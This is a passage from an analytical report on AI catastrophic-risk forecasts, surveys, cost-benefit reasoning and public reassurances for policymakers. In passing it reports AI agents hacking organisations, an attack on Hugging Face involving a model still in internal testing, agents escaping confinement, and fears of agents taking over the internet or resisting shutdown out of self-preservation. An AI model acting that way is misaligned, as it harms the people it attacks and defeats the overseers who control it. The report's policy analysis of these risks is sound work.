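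The newest surveys ask about less extreme events and set deadlines. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports separate answers for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

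*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no extra precautions. They thought five kinds would still have more than a 10% chance with practical precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

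| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI experts, mid-2026, if progress is slow | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
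| AI experts, mid-2026, if progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| AI experts, late 2025, no extra precautions | A catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | Late 2030 | 21.5% |

The last figure is a mean and the others are medians. A journalist could call any of them the chance of an AI catastrophe, but a $100 billion cyberattack would count only in the last row, and a peaceful takeover of everything by machines might not count in the rows about mass deaths.

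The panels also disagree when their questions are more similar. The median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if it did, a one-in-four chance that this would happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher figure, 21.5%, to just one of their 24 risks, even though their threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths rather than 50. But they also counted harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars, which may explain part of the difference. Saeri and colleagues say their percentages summarise beliefs rather than real-world frequencies.

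The probabilities also depend on who answers. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and the sample probably included too few people from frontier companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which it was drawn. In an extreme case of self-selection at Harvard, people who had chosen to attend an event on existential risk answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median estimate before the event was about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), although their question also asked them to imagine that AI development went unimpeded.

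Close agreement among estimates doesn't necessarily mean they are accurate. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the survey question to 241 AI models. The median was 10%, and 90% of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models had probably all learned from the same published polls, so their agreement adds almost nothing to what those polls showed.

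### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' probability estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

The respondents' opinions formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that humans can control. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters overlapped on some questions, since 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should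 be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, and someone can consistently hold both views.

Field also asked how well respondents knew ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

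Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, the estimates of better-informed experts would be more trustworthy, but the evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that risks are overstated was only −0.23, which means that one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation may arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship. Field also had some respondents read a short passage on AI risk and others read one on another subject, and their views barely changed. A short passage can't replace years of study, but this result doesn't suggest that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments.

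The disagreement therefore seems to be about what kind of thing advanced AI will be. Averaging the two clusters' estimates gives a number that few people in either cluster would accept.

### Small chances of very large losses

The philosopher Huw Price thinks governments should take the risk seriously even without a precise estimate. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals already treat suspected heart attacks this way, examining many healthy people because sending home one person who is having a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

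Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials were openly scornful of the warning, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about 1 in 100. Nobody had run large statistical trials to determine the risk, but the managers still had to decide whether to launch.

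The engineers understood the seals much better than anyone understands a future superintelligence. Price regards this as a difference of degree. He suggests, very roughly, that the risk we accept from AI should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million. No one could prove that AI meets that standard, so a government that required it for building new models would in effect ban them.

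Price puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict AI. Both can be right, because they have different decisions in mind. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a committee that held hearings on it has lost a few days, but a government that banned the technology may have delayed new medicines for years.

### When is a measure worth its cost?

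Price's principle helps governments decide which risks to investigate, but they also need a way to decide which measures to adopt. The simplest rule is to adopt a measure if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, r is the share of that risk the measure would remove, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens and C is the cost of the measure.

Suppose a safety testing programme would cost $10 billion and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. If the programme would remove 10% of the risk, it would break even when the probability of catastrophe, p, is $10 billion ÷ (10% × $100 trillion), or 0.1%. If it would remove only 1% of the risk, the break-even p is 1%. The table also shows the break-even p for more expensive and less effective measures.

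| Cost of the measure | Removes 10% of the risk | Removes 1% | Removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 100% | Never worthwhile |

A government therefore can't choose a policy based on a probability alone. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% should reject a $100 billion measure that removes 0.1% of the risk, while someone with a p(doom) of 0.5% should support a $10 billion measure that removes 10% of it. AI researchers seem to recognize this. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, about half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, but 34% wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years and 34% wanted it to develop more slowly.

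The disagreement between experts also matters less for some decisions than for others. If the $10 billion programme would remove a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile whether the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, 3%, as the AI experts estimate, or 10%. If it would remove only a hundredth, it is worthwhile at 3% and 10% but not at 0.38%. A minister would then need to know which group to believe, but might learn more by finding out whether the programme works. Governments know even less about how much of the risk a programme would remove than about how large the risk is, and few surveys cover the programme's effect.

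The rule requires an estimate of p that assumes the government doesn't adopt the measure. Most survey questions don't specify that assumption. A commenter on Hanania's article observed that some optimistic forecasters must already be assuming that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. If a minister decided not to regulate because of such a forecast, its assumption would no longer hold. Marcus Williams's estimate for a world without regulation or a slowdown is closer to what the rule requires.

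The figure for L is debatable too, since $100 trillion is far too low for human extinction. Valuing each of eight billion lives at just $1 million would raise L to $8,000 trillion and lower the break-even p for the $10 billion programme from 0.1% to about 0.001%.

This leads to the objection that tiny probabilities could justify anything, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the rule would justify any measure that might prevent it, however small the chance and however high the cost. It would also justify the opposite measure if that might prevent extinction too, so it would give no guidance. The problem is much smaller if the loss is finite. If extinction counts as a loss of $100 trillion, a one-in-a-million risk of it would justify spending at most $1 million on a measure that removed 1% of that risk.

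Price replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI because experts' probabilities are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider those probabilities baseless, so this reply won't persuade them. Someone who thinks the true risk could be one in a million would have to reject most of the programmes in the table. They would also need a reason to be so confident, when even the superforecasters' median was almost 4,000 times higher.

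A measure may also create risks of its own. If one country slows down, for instance, a less careful rival might take the lead. We can include this by adding a term for the chance q that the measure causes some other disaster with a loss M:

p × r × L > C + q × M

Suppose the probability p of an AI catastrophe is 1% and the loss would be $100 trillion. A $10 billion measure that removes a tenth of the risk then has an expected benefit of $100 billion. If the measure also raises the chance of an equally costly war by 0.05 percentage points, it adds an expected cost of $50 billion and is still worthwhile. If it raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points, the added expected cost is $100 billion and the measure is no longer worthwhile.

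Narayanan and Kapoor go further and think that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk itself. In that case r is negative, so no value of p can justify the restriction, and a higher p strengthens the case against it. But q and a negative r are as hard to estimate as p, because they also concern events without close precedents. Anyone who rejects p(doom) as too speculative for policy should be equally wary of confident claims that safety measures will increase the risk.

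Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Such policies are easy to defend because people don't have to agree on p to support them. But a government that adopted only these would have to turn down the $10 billion programme, even if it believed the programme would remove 10% of the risk. It would be acting as if p were below 0.1%, which is about a quarter of the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100.

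## Do reassurances mislead too, and how have both kinds of claim held up?

A minister who rejects a safety measure because "it won't happen" is also relying on a forecast. The phrase can mean that a disaster is impossible, unlikely, distant or preventable, and the right policy depends on which. Nobody should spend money on an impossible disaster, but an unlikely one may still justify cheap precautions. If the disaster is distant, the government can pay for research now and write rules later. If it is preventable, the reassurance is a reason to act, because someone has to prevent the disaster.

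### "Hoax" and "0% chance"

On 14 September 2026, President Trump wrote that AI taking over the world, destroying humanity "and all other things bad" was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Read literally, this covers every harm from any AI system, including frauds that people have already committed with AI. The next day, Speaker Johnson told reporters that the hoax was the idea that everyone will be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. This reading is much narrower, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could agree that everyone probably won't be dead in ten years.

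Trump's other remarks that day were less absolute than "impossible". CBN's *Whole Thing Is a Hoax* reports that he told a technology conference by phone that "we have to be a little bit careful" and act prudently. He also wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over AI companies (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*), and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If AI stays safe because a capable president uses these powers, the danger is preventable rather than imaginary. Trump can offer that protection only until his term ends in January 2029, almost two years before the end of the decade that worried Coxon.

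Jensen Huang of Nvidia was more precise, telling CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, according to Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*. His claim is clearer than most warnings because it specifies an event and a date and has no conditions. But no evidence could justify a probability of exactly zero, and someone who really started from zero could never revise it, even if AI agents took over the internet in 2028. Huang may have meant only that the chance is too small to worry about. Many people would consider one in a thousand that small, but it would be enough for the $10 billion testing programme in the earlier example to break even. A few days after making this prediction, Huang called for "enough predictions" (Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*).

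BOL News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pushes back on AI doomsday claims* reports that Huang called extinction forecasts "not grounded in science" and said governments should regulate actual harm rather than theoretical harm. He compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. The comparison works well for failures that people can learn from, but badly for a first failure that kills everyone. Each car crash killed only a few people, and engineers and governments responded over decades with better brakes, seat belts and driving tests.

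Huang also called safety "paramount" and said companies should go as fast as they can, "but not faster than we should", which Amodei could have said too. A week after the interview, Nvidia launched software for confining AI agents and said the software could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. So Huang denies that AI will end the world by 2030, but he doesn't deny that agents can escape control, and a legislator can't fairly cite him as saying that AI is harmless. But *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he opposes new AI regulation and prefers existing laws.

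### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, became more dismissive of AI risks while the evidence for at least some of them grew. In May 2025, he made the fairly careful argument that job loss and a superintelligence beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). AI agents then hacked several organisations. By September 2026, he and his podcast co-hosts were nevertheless suggesting that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop", according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026).

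In between, Sacks popularised the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) explains that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors in the effective altruism movement. Sacks argued that this money had turned Americans against AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

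The funding is real, and a politician who hears the same warning from ten organisations should know if one donor pays for all ten. But the poll can't show that the money changed anyone's mind, because China and the United States differ in many other ways. If the money had changed minds, Americans would presumably worry most about extinction, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. The organisations also disagree with each other. Mowshowitz, in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, points out that many people who fear extinction think Anthropic has sold out.

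Even if Sacks were right about the money, that would explain why people hear warnings without showing whether the warnings are true. The phrase can't help a minister decide what to allow, because it doesn't specify which AI systems are safe, for how long or under what conditions.

### Is existing law enough?

According to the Los Angeles Times, Trump has also argued that American law already bans companies from creating dangerous technologies and punishes them for the damage their products cause. This is a better argument than "hoax". Fraud and racial discrimination in hiring are illegal whether or not they involve AI, and a company whose AI agents hack a hospital can expect to be sued.

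The argument is strongest when a victim can identify the company responsible and the company can pay. It is weaker for very large disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, so if it were purely self-interested, it would spend no more than that to remove the risk. Liability also can't compensate the victims of an extinction.

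Existing law may therefore be enough to deal with many present harms but provide too little incentive to prevent catastrophes. A legislator who hears that "we already have laws" should ask which law would apply before a dangerous model causes damage.

### AI as a normal technology

The most developed scholarly reassurance comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also argued against using p(doom) in policy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

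Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: the invention of better AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and businesses. Each stage takes time. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model, for example, still has to test it, train its staff and work out who is responsible for mistakes. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the models improve quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harms that nobody predicted.

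This reassurance covers today's AI and much more advanced systems, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that they don't know what comes after the world they describe. They also describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities, so a minister could accept their forecast and still worry about a 5% chance of something much worse.

The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the claim that risks arise at deployment, since at least one of the models involved was still in internal testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent access to the internet is a kind of deployment, whatever the company calls it. That would keep the claim consistent with the attack, but regulators would then have to monitor what companies do inside their laboratories as well as what they sell.

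In September 2026, Narayanan added a condition. He expects people to remain in control as long as they take part in enough steps of AI development, but thinks this could change if AI systems built their successors in a fully closed loop. He considers that loop a better target for regulation than the computing power used in training. The best-known advocate of treating AI as a normal technology therefore supports the idea of regulating something that Amodei and Coxon fear.

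People who know only the essay's title can easily miss this. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, predicts that people will misinterpret the label and points out that the argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, job losses and other present harms. A lobbyist who used "AI is normal technology" to oppose a law against deepfakes would be misusing it.

The futurist Ramez Naam made a narrower argument in September 2026. He estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, one of his reasons was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating yet. Two months later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models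 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up.

This weakens one of Naam's reasons but leaves others, such as the rising cost of each further improvement. METR's finding covers a single company, and Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from the public report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam had acknowledged that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Unlike the "hoax" claim, his argument was specific enough for new evidence to count against it.

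### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump's main objection to slowing down is that "whoever wins AI wins". The phrase doesn't specify what the United States would have to do to win. Winning could mean building the first superintelligence, selling the most AI services or having the strongest AI-equipped army. The race also has no finish line, so no American government could ever announce that it was over and that it was safe to slow down.

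It is also a clear case of expectation-setting. If officials in Washington believe that second place means losing everything, they will see any delay as reckless and fund faster development. Officials in Beijing then have more reason to hurry, which seems to confirm what Washington believed. Sacks applied this reasoning to testing models before release and predicted that "China's gonna win if we do this", but he didn't say how long a test would have to take for that to happen.

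The phrase also makes winning seem so valuable that no safety measure could justify reducing the chance of it. This resembles the mistake of treating extinction as an infinite loss. A government still needs to know how much a three-month test would reduce both its chance of winning and the chance of a disaster. Trump has added that America is leading "by a lot". If so, it can be more cautious than a country that is only just ahead.

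But there is a serious case for the race argument. A country with much better AI might be able to break into its rivals' computer networks while protecting its own. An early lead could also grow. Suppose one country is six months ahead, and AI then doubles the speed of its research while its rival's speed stays the same. Over the next six months, the leader makes a year's progress at the old pace and the rival makes six months' progress, so the lead grows to a year. Amodei wants to slow down, but he also considers a Chinese lead a grave danger.

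But this case depends on AI speeding up its own development, which is also why many people fear losing control of it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, having the best model for a few months matters much less than using AI well for 20 years. A politician can't consistently use both the race argument and the normal-technology argument at full strength against the same regulation. Trump's combination, that AI could decide everything but could not take over, is at least consistent, because a powerful weapon can remain under its owner's control, but he would still need evidence that AI will remain under control.

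Warnings have probably encouraged the race too. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that campaigners who announced that world-changing AI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on the technology.

### How dated claims have turned out

The table scores some well-known claims as of 5 December 2026. It includes forecasts about technology and about its effects on society, and several are not yet due.

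| Claim | Testable reading | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019: the full GPT-2 model could help people produce fake news and spam | People noticeably misuse GPT-2 | Little sign of this |
| Many commentators: AI will soon manipulate elections | AI fakes sway a major election | Had not happened by September 2025 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021: a year-by-year forecast up to 2026 | AI and society develop as described | Technology largely right, social effects mostly wrong |
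| AI researchers, October 2023: AI has an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2050 | This is decades away | Wrong: AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | 90% of all code by September 2025 | Missed |
| The same forecast | 90% of Anthropic's own code | True by September 2026 |
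| Amodei, May 2025: AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years | Half are gone by May 2030 because of AI | Not yet due |
| Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, February 2026: AI will automate most white-collar tasks in 12 to 18 months | AI can do most such tasks by August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, September 2026: agents could be capable of taking over the internet in 6 to 12 months | They have this ability by September 2027 | Not yet due |
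| Huang, September 2026: 0% chance that the world ends in 2030 | People are alive in 2031 | Not yet due |

GPT-2 was a text generator, very weak by today's standards. OpenAI first released only a small version, calling the limited release an experiment, and published the full model in November 2019 after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay can't explain why so little went wrong, because two graduate students had released their own copy that August. OpenAI's caution was premature, but it had given a reason to wait and had not predicted disaster. Worrying about machine-written spam became much more reasonable a few years later, when models wrote far better.

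Amodei's coding forecast shows how much a prediction's accuracy can depend on how it is read. According to *Nobody Answers for the Lie They Sold*, he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…*, Stinebrickner-Kauffman reports him saying that it could be writing 90% of all code before the end of the year. The first version doesn't specify whose code he meant. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. September was a year after Amodei's six months ran out, although Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier.

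Narayanan agrees that many software teams have more or less reached 100%. He adds that companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, so the social consequences many people expected did not follow. Kokotajlo's record is similar. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about almost everything concerning superintelligence, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" and report that he conceded his social predictions were not.

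The job forecasts will be hard to score even after their deadlines pass, because someone will have to decide what caused each job loss. The software company Intuit cut about 17% of its staff in May 2026, and Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* listed the cut among layoffs that companies had blamed at least partly on AI. But Intuit's chief executive said that none of the company's cut had to do with AI, according to *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, which fits Amodei's warning but also fits a slump after companies overhired during the pandemic. Suleyman's forecast concerns tasks, so it could come true without many people losing their jobs.

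Andreessen's opposite forecast is even harder to score. In April 2026, he called stories of AI job losses "all fake" and promised a "massive jobs boom", but gave no date or number.

The clearest failure in the table is a forecast that a capability was distant. In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, the median researcher expected AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 27 years. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, about three years later. A minister who had planned around 2050 would have been badly unprepared, although an even chance by that date does allow for an earlier success.

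This record doesn't support the writer Casey Mock's claim, which Marcus quotes with approval, that the "doomer community" has been wrong almost without exception. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee who criticises the same community in *Iron Makes Iron*, concedes that it has got "an awful lot about AI right". But the record doesn't show that the community is right about extinction, because people can correctly predict what a model will be able to do and still be wrong about its effects on the world.

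### Why the table can't settle the argument

The claims in the table are not a fair sample. They are there because they became famous, and people tend to remember forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong. Most also have dates, so the table over-represents speakers who were confident enough to give one. Sacks and Andreessen can avoid a bad score by giving no deadline, as can anyone who warns of disaster "soon".

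Timing also distorts the results. Until its stated period ends, a warning that something will happen by 2030 can only be proved right, while a claim that something is at least 20 years away can only be proved wrong. Warnings with short deadlines also come due first, so an early count will include many of the most alarmed forecasters and few of those who gave longer deadlines.

Many forecasts are probabilities, which a single outcome can't refute. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. If neither happens by May 2027, he may still have been right about the chance. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, compares this to the statistician Nate Silver giving Donald Trump a real chance in 2016. If Hillary Clinton had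 won, Silver should have lost a little credibility, but not all of it. Judging the accuracy of such forecasters takes many forecasts. If Christiano gave a 30% chance to each of 100 separate events, about 30 should happen.

Nobody can collect such a record for extinction, and survival is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0%, another puts it at 10%, and a minister thinks they are equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive in 2031, the first forecaster gave that outcome a 100% chance and the second gave it 90%. The minister should then raise the chance that the first was right from 50% to about 53%. The two forecasts imply very different policies, but surviving to 2031 would barely help the minister decide between them.

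A warning looks even worse if it succeeds, because the harm it predicted never happens. If governments slow AI down in 2027 and agents never take over the internet, Trump can say that the danger was a hoax and Amodei can say that the slowdown worked. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might misread the new year's date, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the problem had been imaginary. Countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries may have benefited from repairs made by foreign software suppliers.

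Such comparisons may be possible for some AI dangers. If some companies confine their agents during tests and others don't, researchers can count how many agents escape in each group. But if a danger would affect everyone at once, researchers can't compare outcomes for those who heeded the warning with outcomes for those who ignored it.

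## What would make claims about AI risk more useful to policymakers?

Policymakers have to decide before they know which forecasters were right, so they need claims clear enough to compare. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have worked on this problem for decades because they also advise governments about events that may never happen.

### What people hear in "very likely"

In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, took this to mean about a 65% chance. When he asked his colleagues, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to Collins in *Words of estimative probability*.

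US intelligence agencies now have a fixed scale for expressing probability in words. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) known as ICD 203, assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a different seven-term scale. For *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked several hundred ordinary Americans for the lowest, highest and best number for each term, and used the answers to work out what the terms mean to the public.

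| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | Ordinary American usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 80–95% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 55–80% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 20–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5–20% | 0–15% |

An intelligence analyst could therefore call a 40% risk "unlikely", while an IPCC author could not.

Publishing a scale that defines probability terms doesn't help much if readers have to look it up. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table, and others saw a range of numbers beside each term. With numbers in the sentence,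 41% of the estimates fell outside the IPCC's range, compared with 53% without them. The median reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, which is closer to the IPCC's meaning but still too high. The researchers had rewritten a few sentences with double negatives, such as "very unlikely that hot extremes... will not continue", so some of the errors may have come from confusing grammar.

A later study collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people took the IPCC's probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Most read "very likely" as around 70%, according to Fordham University. Printing the numerical range beside the term raised the share of correct readings from 27% to 40%. Readers who had only a link to the table of ranges opened it one time in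 eight.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the US intelligence community's scale, which gives each probability word a numerical range, on 924 people, most of them Australian. The study measured how far the range each participant assigned to a word overlapped with the official one. The overlap averaged 32% when participants saw only the word and 66% when the official range followed it in brackets. Pop-up notes and linked tables helped much less.

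Printing the number beside the word helps and is easy to do, but 60% of readings in the large climate study were still wrong. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that readers may have let their own views of climate change influence their answers. A legislator who already thinks AI risk is a hoax might let that view influence how they read a probability.

Another option is to redefine the words to match ordinary usage. When Ho and colleagues tried this, between 41% and 50% of British and Australian estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's. But the new range for "very likely" is at least twice as wide as the IPCC's, so estimates fall within it more easily and it is less informative.

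Words are least useful for describing small probabilities. The lowest step on the intelligence scale, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%. The $10 billion testing programme in the earlier example broke even at a risk of 0.1%, so at a risk of "almost no chance" its expected benefit would be at least ten times its cost. People who warn of extinction or dismiss it should therefore give a numerical probability.

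ICD 203 also covers most of the other things that claims about AI leave open. It requires analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, state the assumptions their argument depends on, and identify signs that would change their judgement. They must also keep their confidence separate from the likelihood, because someone can be very sure that a risk is about 5% or only guessing. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief says that analysts rarely use the likelihood scale, calls it cumbersome, and notes that much of the best advice is given in quick emails and phone calls.

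### One warning and one reassurance, rewritten

Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" has a number but no date. He explained that he meant scenarios that could destabilise society, threaten humanity's existence or involve severe misuse, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Those are still several outcomes with one probability. A more useful version would choose one of them. The figures here are invented, and Amodei has not endorsed them:

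> If Congress passes no new limits on frontier models, there is a 5% chance that by the end of 2028, AI agents acting without human instructions will cause at least $500 billion of damage in a single incident. I would lower this to 1% if outside evaluators monitored every leading company's agents for a year and found none that broke into systems without permission.

President Trump's statement that AI taking over the world is a "hoax" could become a forecast about the same event, again with invented figures:

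> If Congress passes no new limits on frontier models, there is a 0.1% chance that by the end of 2028, AI agents acting without human instructions will cause at least $500 billion of damage in a single incident. I would raise this to 2% if agents kept control of another company's computers for a week after their developer tried to stop them.

A minister can now calculate how much the disagreement matters. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and the damage would be exactly $500 billion. The measure is worth up to $2.5 billion to someone who believes the warning (5% × 10% × $500 billion) and up to $50 million to someone who believes the reassurance. Both should support a measure that costs $20 million and oppose one that costs $10 billion. They disagree only about measures that cost between $50 million and $2.5 billion, and the government could pay someone to look for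 the evidence each has named.

Neither sentence covers extinction. A speaker worried about extinction would need to give a separate probability for it and explain what could lower that probability before the event.

### What precision loses

A precise statement attracts fewer signatures. If the extinction statement had put the risk between 1% and 10%, at least half of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament could not have signed it honestly.

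A more precise warning may have less emotional force. Coxon's remark that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" made headlines in several countries, and few editors would put a 5% chance of $500 billion in damage on a front page. But naming a specific outcome doesn't have to weaken a message, since the Seismic Foundation's respondents found messages about jobs and children more motivating than messages about extinction. A warning probably becomes dull because of the probabilities and conditions attached to it.

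Ho and colleagues note that many people avoid numbers because giving one seems like claiming more knowledge than anyone has. Speakers can solve this by giving a range. In the 2009 experiment, participants who saw narrower ranges beside the words gave narrower ranges themselves, so readers notice how uncertain a speaker is.

Organisers of open letters could keep a short statement that everyone agrees on and ask each signatory to add a probability, a date and a preferred policy. Readers would then see how many people are worried and how much they disagree. Some signatories would leave these answers blank, and legislators could ask them why.

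### Reports, evaluators and employees

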